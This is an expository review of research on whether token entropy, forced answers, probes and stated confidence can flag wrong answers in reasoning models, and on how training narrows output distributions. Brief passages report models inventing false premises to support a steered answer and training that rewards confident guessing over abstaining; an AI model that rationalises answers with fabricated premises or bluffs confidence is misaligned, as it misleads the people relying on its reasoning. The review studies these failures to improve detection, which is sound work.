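Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, asked how much of a trace one has to see to predict that its answer will be wrong. They computed five measures at every token:

- the entropy
- the gap between the two highest probabilities
- the surprise of the most probable token
- the number of tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability
- the share of candidates at least 90% as likely as the favourite

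The mean and maximum of each give ten features. A logistic regression used these to predict failure separately from the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and from the whole trace. Failing traces tend to be longer, so Thoria and colleagues cut off everything after the final answer to keep the features from just measuring length.

They score the predictions by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the classifier flags. Lowering the flagging threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. PR-AUC is the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores the share of answers that are wrong, so 0.4 is well above chance if a tenth of the answers are wrong but below chance if half are.

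Thoria and colleagues tested models from Qwen3.5-2B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on mathematics, science and programming. They count 23 model-dataset pairs because they split one of the 20 pairs into four levels of difficulty. In 14 of the 23, an early part of the trace predicted failure better than the whole trace. For Gemma4-31B on LiveCodeBench, PR-AUC was 0.430 from the first 256 tokens and 0.374 from the whole trace. They call this pattern committed failure, and they call the end of the most predictive window the commitment point. In the other nine pairs, which they call persistent uncertainty, the early windows had no clear advantage. For GPT-4o on MATH-500, PR-AUC rose from 0.376 with the first 128 tokens to 0.545 with the whole trace.

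The pooled advantage of the early window in the 14 committed pairs was only 0.013 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.020). If precision rose by that much at every level of recall, about one more in every hundred flagged answers would actually be wrong. Even this is probably too high, because a pair counts as committed only if its best early window beats the whole trace. That rule guarantees a positive gain in all 14 pairs, which undermines the reported p-value of 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ for that result. Picking the best of several noisy windows inflates the average further. For most of the pairs, the confidence interval for the gain includes zero.

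Another, simpler explanation for why later tokens hurt the prediction is that the features are averages and maxima. Averaging over 2,560 tokens dilutes a signal in the first 256, and a harmless later spike can replace an informative early maximum. Since the whole trace includes the early window, a classifier with separate early and late features might predict at least as well from the whole trace as from the early window alone.

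"Committed failure" here means that early signals predict failure best, which doesn't imply that entropy was low or that the model had stopped considering other approaches. The pattern would look the same if failing traces began with unusually high entropy, perhaps because the question was hard, and an entropy trigger could detect that. The commitment point is a property of a whole dataset, so a program can't use it to detect when a particular trace has gone wrong. To show that models really commit there, someone would have to resample from that point and count how many continuations recover.

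### Where resampling finds the turning points

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled GPT-3.5's responses. At every position in a response, they took each candidate token with a probability of at least 5%, had the model continue from it 30 times, and tallied the final answers. They then weighted the tallies by the token probabilities to estimate how likely each final answer was from that position.

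One question required identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, stayed the most likely one for the first 33 tokens. Then the model wrote "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara", and from there almost every continuation ended in that wrong answer. In the next step of its reasoning, the model placed Sara in a film she was not in. The researchers estimated the model's confidence at about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last, so certainty in the final words doesn't reliably show how uncertain the model was earlier.

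Neither a jump like this nor a genuine cliff can happen at a near-certain token. In a physics question from the same study, the answer depended on whether the model wrote "9" or "8", which had probabilities of 54% and 29%. The entropy there was at least 0.99 nats. A trigger that checked that token would have been on time, but it couldn't have distinguished this token from uncertain tokens that mattered less.

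Many answers have no such turning point. The model made at least one clear change on 63% of questions in a task of joining the last letters of names, 43% in the general-knowledge test MMLU, 27% in grade-school mathematics and none in a coin-flip puzzle. In most of the others, it favoured one answer from beginning to end. Changes often came in the middle of the mathematics answers and near the end of the MMLU answers.

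With only 30 continuations per candidate, some of the smaller changes may be noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) drew 200 continuations per candidate on 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 on two of them. The curves flattened as they drew more samples, except at a few sharp forks. The fluctuations shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as expected from pure sampling noise. The study covers two 8-billion-parameter models and fairly short answers, so long traces may behave differently.

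Near the forks, measuring less often made the estimated answer distribution less accurate. The average error was 0.067 when the researchers measured every fourth token and 0.159 when they measured every sixteenth. It stayed near 0.16 at spacings of 32 to 64 tokens, by which point they had effectively missed the fork. Gaps between checks are a bigger problem for an entropy monitor. The answer distribution stays changed after a fork, so a later measurement can still show that something happened, but entropy may return to normal at the next token.

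Tokens can also be uncertain after the outcome is settled. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compares ways of choosing where to branch during training. In one trace from a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model on AIME 2025, the researchers estimated the probability of success at 128 line breaks. Six of the ten branch points chosen by token uncertainty fell where every sampled continuation already reached the right answer. The trace was picked as an illustration, and those six points led to a right answer rather than a wrong one. If uncertainty behaves similarly after a model has committed to a wrong answer, a trigger could fire repeatedly where a different continuation would not change the outcome.

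Resampling takes too much computation to run while a user waits. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) treats it as a tool for analysing text after it has been generated, and looks for signs that take less computation to detect in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing each token.

### When the final answer takes shape

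A cheaper test is to interrupt the trace and make the model answer at once. Xu and colleagues did this after every reasoning step and averaged the entropy over the tokens of the forced answer. They found two phases, a long stretch of high entropy followed by a sharp drop to a low and stable level. On easy problems, the drop came 30% to 34% of the way through the trace, depending on the model, and on hard ones 52% to 56%. (The average curve exaggerates the sharpness, because they lined up the traces at the steepest drop in each.)

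Accuracy was below 20% before the drop in entropy and above 60% after it. Low entropy in the forced answer is therefore associated with being right, but accuracy levels off not far above 60%, so many confident answers are still wrong. Overall, traces that settled earlier were more often correct, with correlations between timing and accuracy of −0.26 to −0.45. A rule that treated early confidence as a fault would therefore mostly interrupt good answers.

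Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located the change more precisely. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the probability of the most likely first token. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise from one sentence to the next was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so most of the change usually happens at one sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. This boundary came after 13% to 23% of the trace in a Gemma model and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. The text after it contained a lot of hedging and rechecking, which rarely changed the answer.

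This evidence is indirect for confident errors. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning had raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5, so the boundaries they measured are mainly commitments to right answers. Commitments to wrong answers may look the same, but they didn't test that.

Forced answers are also better evidence of when a model settles on an answer than of when it settles on an approach. If a model picks the wrong formula in its second paragraph and finishes the calculation in its tenth, its forced answers stay uncertain until the calculation is done. Resampling from the third paragraph would show that nearly every continuation uses the wrong formula. A model can therefore commit to an approach well before the 30% to 56% that Xu and colleagues measured, which is consistent with the early error onsets in the traces of Zhu and colleagues.

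### How firm a commitment is

In the traces of Scalena and colleagues, the model often makes confident guesses (average probability 0.69) before the boundary and later abandons them. A program monitoring the trace as it is generated can't distinguish these guesses from the final commitment, because both are confident answers and only a comparison with the final answer separates them.

To test how much the later text matters, they changed some of the numbers in AIME traces by up to five. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b kept its original answer in 61% of the runs, compared with 95% when they altered 20% of those after it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because in the first condition they also removed the later text, where the model might have noticed the errors. Altering half of the numbers after the boundary still changed 28% of the answers, so the later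 text does have some effect.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead measures commitment with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a model's final answer from its activations up to a given point. In one DeepSeek-R1 trace, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right for Python 2, but the question specified Python 3. At step 38 the model corrected its answer for Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed too. A model can therefore still recover after the probe shows high confidence in a wrong answer midway through the reasoning.

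Zur and colleagues tested how firmly the model had committed to an answer by changing its activations. They took the average difference in activations between answers that ended in the right option and answers that didn't, and added it while the model continued the book problem. This steered the model to "3% profit" fairly often before it had written "loss", and almost never afterwards. Across positions, steering success had a correlation of 0.57 with the probability the model still gave to the right answer (both on logarithmic scales). They tested steering on only four questions with one small model, but the result fits the idea that a model is easiest to correct while it still gives the right answer a meaningful probability.

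### Commitment before the first token

Some traces have no such period. Boppana and colleagues found that in 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe assigned the final answer a probability of at least 90% from the first step to the last. In these traces, the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation less than half as often as in the others (0.020 times per step against 0.045). A trigger that looks for words marking these events would therefore have fewer to detect.

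The pattern depends on the task and the model. On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, the probe began near chance and improved gradually, so the model seemed to work out its answer along the way. For the smallest DeepSeek model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe also began near chance on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. If this holds more widely, larger models will more often have an answer, right or wrong, before they start reasoning about a familiar question.

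Two other studies find that models commit before any visible reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes applied before the first word of reasoning predicted the model's eventual answer with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. Steering the model along the probe's direction often reversed the answer, and the model sometimes then produced false premises to support the new one. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that before a reasoning model begins to reason, its activations already encode its decision to use a tool.

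Similarly, Qwen3-8B gave WALK a probability of 0.99 on the car wash question before writing anything. Even a trigger that fires at the first token then comes after the model has committed, and deleting the whole trace only returns the model to the prompt that produced the same preference. The second attempt has to differ in some other way, such as by having the model reason at length before it answers.

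## What does a model's confidence say about whether it is right?

On the car wash question, Qwen3-8B gave WALK a probability of 0.99 as the next token and was wrong. Reading this as a 99% chance of being right assumes that the next token settles the answer and that the model is right about as often as its probabilities suggest. Each assumption holds only in some settings.

### Next token, final answer and truth

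Token entropy measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. The model's uncertainty about the final answer is how much the answers would vary if it completed its response many times. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so the model's probabilities can't establish it.

Token entropy can be high even when the model is certain of the answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France starts to write "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.3 and "France's capital is Paris" with 0.2. The entropy at the first token is 1.03 nats, more than three times the HRBench threshold for Qwen3.5, but every continuation gives the same answer. On the car wash question, the model's answer, WALK, is wrong, but the entropy over the two answer words is 0.056 nats. Measuring uncertainty about the answer would remove the false alarm about Paris, but it would not flag WALK, because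 the model is nearly certain of both the word and the answer.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use examples like the one about Paris to motivate a measure that ignores wording:

1. The model answers the same question ten times.
2. A second language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question.
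3. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group C, rescales the totals to sum to one, and computes the entropy over groups.

SE = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

A simpler version sets P(C) to the fraction of the ten answers that fall in group C. If six answers name one protein variant as the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and four name another, the semantic entropy is 0.673 nats. It is zero if all ten answers are different ways of writing "Paris", because they all fall in one group.

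Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for entropy that treats each wording as a separate answer. The models were from Llama 2's generation, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. The step that groups answers by meaning also makes mistakes. In one example it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", which made the model look uncertain about a date it had given consistently.

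Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They say it does not address systematic reasoning errors that leave a model confidently wrong. If Qwen3-8B answered the car wash question ten times with a 0.99 chance of WALK each time, there would be about a 90% chance that all ten answers agreed, which would give a semantic entropy of zero. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all share its meaning, so the sampled answers show no sign of uncertainty.

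### Calibration and discrimination

A model has good calibration if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it gets about 80% of its answers right when its confidence is 80%. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts n answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps weighted by the number of answers n_b in bin b:

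ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

If a model gives 600 answers at 95% confidence, of which 90% are right, and 400 at 65% confidence, of which 55% are right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

Discrimination is how well the confidence scores separate wrong answers from right ones, whatever their absolute values. The two properties can come apart completely. Here are two imaginary models that each get 80% of their answers right, with ECE computed over ten equal bins:

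| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.188 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers. Model B is badly overconfident, yet a trigger set at 0.985 would catch every error without a false alarm. A trigger therefore needs discrimination, while calibration matters more to a person who reads the confidence score as a probability, or to a designer who has to choose a threshold without labelled examples.

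A well-calibrated model still makes many confident errors. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at 95% confidence, about 50 are wrong, and a trigger that fires below 90% catches none of them. If the model also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence, the trigger fires on all of them, catching about 40 errors and raising about 60 false alarms. More than half of the roughly 90 errors are still missed, because the confident group has ten times as many answers and so contains more of the errors.

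### The case for confidence signals

Much of the optimism that a model's confidence indicates whether it is right comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). They tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options by letter, the probabilities the largest models gave the letters matched how often those options were right. This match, called calibration, improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

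Calibration here depends on the question format. Each option is a single token, so uncertainty about the next token is the same as uncertainty about the answer. Kadavath and colleagues would not expect good calibration if the model couldn't see the options first, because it would have to divide its probability among different wordings of the same answer. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration considerably worse.

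For open-ended questions, they had the model propose an answer and then judge whether it was true or false, using the probability of "True" as the confidence score. Keeping only the answers that scored above 0.5 raised accuracy on trivia, arithmetic, word problems and code. The scores worked better when the model first saw several of its own alternative answers. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of questions, but the predictions were poorly calibrated there.

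More recently, *The First Token Knows* (2026) found that token probabilities from one pass did at least as well as repeated sampling on short factual questions. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, confidence at the first token of the answer had a mean AUROC of 0.820, against 0.793 for agreement in meaning between several sampled answers and 0.700 for the confidence the models stated in words. This doesn't contradict Farquhar and colleagues, whose main tests used whole sentences. The first token often decides the content of a short answer but may only decide the phrasing of a sentence. A long reasoning trace is more like a sentence, and it has no obvious single token at which to measure confidence.

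Good calibration on older multiple-choice tests may not carry over to small reasoning models. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tests an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on school science questions. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.383 when confidence was measured by token likelihoods and 0.320 when the model judged its own answer as true or false.

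### Confidence that models state in words

Many commercial models don't return token probabilities, so researchers ask them to state their confidence as a percentage instead. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, with a preregistered analysis plan. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

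The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and substantially underconfident on easy ones. This pattern arises whenever accuracy falls faster than confidence as the questions get harder. It is a problem for a trigger because errors are most common on hard questions. In the LifeEval task, the model had to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. With a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%.

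The five reasoning models in the study were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the six chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. But LifeEval tests how well a model estimates the odds of an uncertain event, and a model can do that well without being able to notice a mistake in its own reasoning.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They also report the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It depends on both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. Random guessing among four options at a stated 25% scores 0.1875.

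| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

Flash-Lite mostly stated a confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100%, with little relation to whether it was right. The best models were about as well calibrated as the volunteer, who had internet access but only a minute per question. Half of the questions ask for details like the fifth word of a chapter in a novel, or the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. A model can score well on these by recognising that it cannot know the answer, which is probably easier than recognising a flaw in an argument it has just written.

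Small models' stated confidence is far less informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training can reduce this overconfidence.

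### Confidence during a reasoning trace

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, measured token confidence and answer entropy after each step of a solution. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B on 300 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, with one solution per problem. Zhao reports that the expected calibration error (ECE) of token confidence rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth, which makes the model look increasingly overconfident.

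The numbers don't support that reading. Zhao converts ℓ, the mean log-probability of a step's tokens, to a confidence score with

c = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ + 1.5))

Since ℓ can't be above zero, c can't be above 0.818, however certain the model is. At the first step, all 300 problems scored between 0.802 and 0.818. The model got 63% of them right, and the ECE of 0.186 is just the gap between this near-constant score and 0.63. Zhao reports that mean confidence stayed about the same at later steps, so the ECE of 0.312 at the eighth step implies that about half of the solutions that got that far were right. Longer solutions were wrong more often, which is unsurprising because harder problems need more steps. Only 42 solutions reached the eighth step according to one table, and 25 in another.

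Zhao also tried the formula without the added 1.5. That version caps the score at 0.5. Under it, the model looks underconfident at the first step, and the same fall in accuracy would make its calibration appear to improve. The reported increase therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of formula.

The result for answer entropy is more useful. After each step, Zhao had the model complete the solution five times and computed the entropy of the five final answers. This is uncertainty about the answer, so it is closer to semantic entropy than to token entropy. Zhao calls a solution monotone if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next. The percentages imply these counts:

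| Answer entropy | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never rose | 152 | 69 | 68.8% |
| Rose at least once | 37 | 42 | 46.8% |

The total drop in entropy did not predict whether a solution was correct. The drop was slightly larger on average in wrong solutions, some of which converged quickly on a wrong answer.

Zhao describes the entropy of monotone solutions as decreasing at every step, but the rule also accepts entropy that stays flat. If all five completions give the same wrong answer from the first step onwards, the entropy is always zero and the solution counts as monotone. This helps to explain why 69 of the 111 wrong solutions (62%) were monotone, and a trigger that fires when entropy rises would have missed them.

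The 22-point gap between the two groups is probably too large as well. Zhao repeated the experiment with three other random seeds and found gaps of 5 to 14 points. On all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, monotone solutions were right 93.2% of the time and the others 81.7%. Overall accuracy there was about 90%, compared with 63% in the main experiment with the same model. Zhao doesn't explain this difference, which is too big to be chance. The gap between monotone and other solutions was larger on the harder MATH-500 problems (63.7% against 30.4%), but only 27% of solutions there were monotone. The signal is real, but its strength varies a lot between settings.

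Different measures of confidence also disagree about the same trace. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored each step by its token probabilities, by how often ten fresh continuations agreed with it, and by how decisive its wording was. The token score is the one that *MixReasoning* uses, divided by 8 and capped at 1. These are the averages for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on three sets of questions:

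| Questions | Accuracy | Token score | Agreement | Decisive wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 76.2% | 0.674 | 0.746 | 0.666 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 62.8% | 0.909 | 0.734 | 0.834 |
| HLE (expert questions in many fields) | 6.3% | 0.726 | 0.653 | 0.680 |

The token score isn't a probability, so the gap between 0.726 and 6.3% can't be read as a calibration error. But the model's token score was higher on HLE, where it got nearly everything wrong, than on LegalBench, where it got three quarters right. A single threshold across both sets would therefore trigger more re-thinking on LegalBench, the easier one. The larger QwQ-32B had a higher token score on LegalBench than on HLE, so this reversal doesn't occur in every model.

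### Confident errors about facts the model knows

A model can be confidently wrong because it learned something false, in which case thinking for longer may not help. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked instead for confident errors about facts the model can state correctly. A larger follow-up, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, finds them in three steps:

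1. The model answers a trivia question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. If all six answers are right, the model counts as knowing the fact.
2. The researchers put the question in a different prompt, for example after an instruction to be accurate, and check whether the greedy answer is now wrong.
3. They measure the model's certainty in the wrong answer by the probability of its first token, by that token's lead over the runner-up, or by semantic entropy.

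Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when instructed to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". When the prompt changed, three models made errors on 4% to 14% of the facts they knew. Of these errors, 9% to 43% counted as high-certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Semantic entropy also missed some of them, with 11% to 31% of the two Mistral models' errors counting as certain by that measure.

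These errors also recurred across different prompts more often than other errors, which suggests they aren't just noise. Adjusting the models' internal activations corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts but under 8% of those on unknown ones, so the test seems to identify facts the model has stored.

However, both "known" and "certain" are fairly loose terms. The five samples used a temperature of 0.5, which favours the most probable answer. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and one wrong answer 0.3, sampling at this temperature changes these to 0.84 and 0.16. There would then be a 43% chance that all five samples were right, and the fact would be classed as known even though the model was quite unsure of it.

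The threshold for certainty is the probability that best separates right answers from wrong ones. For the base version of Mistral in one setting, it was 0.5, and about 20% of the errors had a higher probability. A token with a probability just above 0.5 has an entropy of about 0.69 nats or more, so a trigger set at 0.3 nats would still fire on it. The instruction-tuned version is more worrying because about 20% of its errors had a probability of at least 0.9, where entropy can fall below 0.3 nats.

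The car wash question resembles these cases, since models can often supply the missing fact when asked directly. A second attempt could recover the missing fact in such cases, but the confidence signal gives little reason to start one.

### Missed errors and false alarms

A trigger's usefulness also depends on how common errors are. In *Rollout Entropy Dynamics*, the blogger jonahsamost monitored Qwen3-4B while training it on mathematics problems, using a trigger that fired when entropy fluctuated strongly within a stretch of text. The trigger fired on 28.0% of failed attempts and 9.3% of successful ones.

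Suppose a trigger with these rates monitors 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. It fires on 56 of the wrong answers and misses the other 144, or 72%. It also fires on about 74 of the 800 right answers. Of its 130 alarms, 57% are therefore false, even though the trigger is three times as likely to fire on a wrong answer as on a right one. The same calculation for other error rates gives:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Errors missed | Alarms that are false |
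|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 86% |
| 20% | 72% | 57% |
| 70% | 72% | 12% |

The bottom row is close to the conditions of the experiment, in which about 70% of attempts failed. A trigger can look precise on problems that are too hard for the model and then raise mostly false alarms in everyday use. Replacing the hand-made rule with a small neural network raised the share of failures detected to 40.0%, with false alarms on 8.9% of successes. The network still misses 60% of the errors, and if 20% of answers are wrong, nearly half of its alarms are false.

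Even this overstates how well the signal detects mistakes, because it partly reflects how hard the question is. jonahsamost tested this by training a classifier on pairs of attempts at the same problem, one right and one wrong, using entropy from matching positions. The classifier picked out the failing attempt 50% to 53% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 60 combinations of model, dataset and certainty measure. In all 60, token certainty scored higher when comparing different questions than when separating right from wrong answers to the same question. The two statistics have different targets, however, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

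Entropy still gives some indication of which answers to the same question are wrong. Ding and colleagues found that wrong answers had higher mean entropy than right ones on most MATH500 problems. But they averaged entropy over each complete answer and then over all the right or wrong answers to a problem, which removes much of the noise. A trigger has to judge one attempt, often before it is finished, and jonahsamost's results are closer to that situation.

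A signal that mainly tracks difficulty can still help to choose between fast and long reasoning, since long reasoning is often worth the extra tokens on hard questions. But a router is designed to estimate difficulty before the model uses any tokens on a fast attempt.

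## Does training make models more confident when they are wrong?

The probabilities that a trigger uses depend on how developers trained the model. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, write answers that people prefer and solve problems. This later training usually lowers token entropy on right and wrong answers alike, so a trigger has less uncertainty to detect. It is less clear whether this training also makes wrong answers harder to tell from right ones.

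### From predicting text to scoring points

In pretraining, the model's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this tends to produce good calibration. If a model gave too much probability to the responses it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the loss, and training would probably find that adjustment. They reprint plots from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, a model now several generations old. The plots show that the pretrained model's confidence matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions, and that the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

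In reinforcement learning, the model generates an attempt at a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable. In mathematics and code, the score is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that A is the right answer to 60% of a large set of similar questions and B is the right answer to the other 40%, and the model can't distinguish the two groups. A well-calibrated model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, which is an entropy of 0.673 nats. Sampling with those probabilities gives an average score of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while always answering A gives 0.60. The model with the highest average score therefore has zero entropy and is wrong on 40% of these questions.

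Reinforcement learning also has trouble undoing an error that is already confident. GRPO, the method Ning and colleagues used, compares attempts at the same problem. The advantage of attempt i, which sets how strongly training pushes its tokens up or down, is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

If every attempt earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. With eight attempts and a 0.99 chance of WALK each time, all eight answers would be WALK in 92% of groups, so most passes over the question would have no effect. Training can still fix the error, because a single DRIVE would be strongly reinforced.

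### Incentives to guess

Kalai and colleagues focus on a related incentive. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. They propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). For a model with probability p of being right, the expected score of answering is

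p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is above t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points.

Human feedback can have a similar effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how reward models trained on people's preferences learn to score confident, fluent answers higher than hedged ones.

These incentives mostly affect what the model writes, and a confidently worded guess can still have high token entropy. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. That variation suggests the probability was spread over many dates, and an entropy trigger might well catch such a guess. It can't catch errors where training has concentrated the probability on one answer.

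### How much the distribution narrows

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this concentration with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens:

B = exp(mean token entropy in nats)

A value of 1 means that every token is certain, and 2 means an even choice between two tokens every time. The branching factor was typically two to five times lower in instruction-tuned models than in their pretrained versions. At the start of a response it sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2. In entropy, that is a drop from 2.48 to 0.18 nats, which ends up below the 0.30 nats that HRBench used as its threshold for Qwen3.5. (Yang and colleagues first discard the least likely tokens, so the full entropy would be somewhat higher.)

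Supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example responses, is sometimes a bigger cause than reinforcement learning. In one series of models tested on story writing, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and preference training by either of two methods then lowered it only to 2.17. In the OLMo-2 family, supervised fine-tuning had a larger effect than preference training on the 7-billion-parameter model, but the reverse was true for the 13-billion-parameter model.

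Some of the lost entropy probably concerned only style. When Yang and colleagues let a small instruction-tuned model insert occasional words into a pretrained model's responses, the branching factor fell quickly. An opening like "Sure" makes the next words more predictable but does not determine whether the answer is right. Losing this entropy removes no useful signal from a trigger and may reduce false alarms.

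The differences were also much smaller on step-by-step science and mathematics questions, with sampling at a temperature of 0.6. The branching factor was 1.35 (0.30 nats per token) for the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, 1.31 (0.27 nats) for its instruction-tuned version and 1.23 (0.21 nats) for a DeepSeek reasoning model built on a Llama of the same size.

Another of their experiments raises a bigger concern about triggers. They gave models a task and a partial plan, followed by a message that something had invalidated part of the plan. The branching factor was higher than after a message that all was going well, but the increase was smaller in heavily aligned models. If contradictions in a model's own reasoning have the same effect, later training would also reduce the rise in entropy that sometimes follows an error.

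### Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning

Researchers call a continuing fall in entropy during reinforcement learning "entropy collapse". *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. The fall reinforces itself because training makes rewarded answers more probable, so the model samples fewer alternatives and later steps have fewer of them to reward. Collapse isn't inevitable, since *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the opposite failure, an "entropy explosion" in which the model becomes too random to learn well.

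One view is that the model gains accuracy by losing entropy. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites a formula that Ganqu Cui and colleagues fitted to training runs, R = −a·exp(H) + b, where R is performance and H is entropy. When *a* is positive, performance reaches its maximum, b − a, at zero entropy.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that training can improve accuracy without collapsing entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and added a reward for entropy that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of the same model trained without the reward, whose entropy collapsed.

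Jin and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on confident errors. Before training, the model generally gave its right answers a higher average log-probability per token than its wrong ones. After ordinary GRPO, both averages were higher and the gap between them was smaller. Rewarding low entropy made the overconfidence worse, and rewarding high entropy reduced it. They conclude that the model had become worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Confidence on wrong answers clearly rose for this model, but a smaller gap doesn't prove worse discrimination. As probabilities approach 1, the log-probabilities within each group also move closer together. If the spread within each group shrinks as much as the gap between the averages, a threshold can separate the groups as well as before.

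### Can a narrower distribution still separate right from wrong?

In principle, entropy can fall while discrimination improves. In this invented example, mean entropies follow a bell curve in each group:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 nats | 0.80 nats | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| After training | 0.20 nats | 0.30 nats | 0.10 | 0.76 |

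A trigger set at 0.7 nats catches 60% of the wrong answers before training and almost none afterwards, even though the signal has improved. A designer would need to reset the threshold after every round of training.

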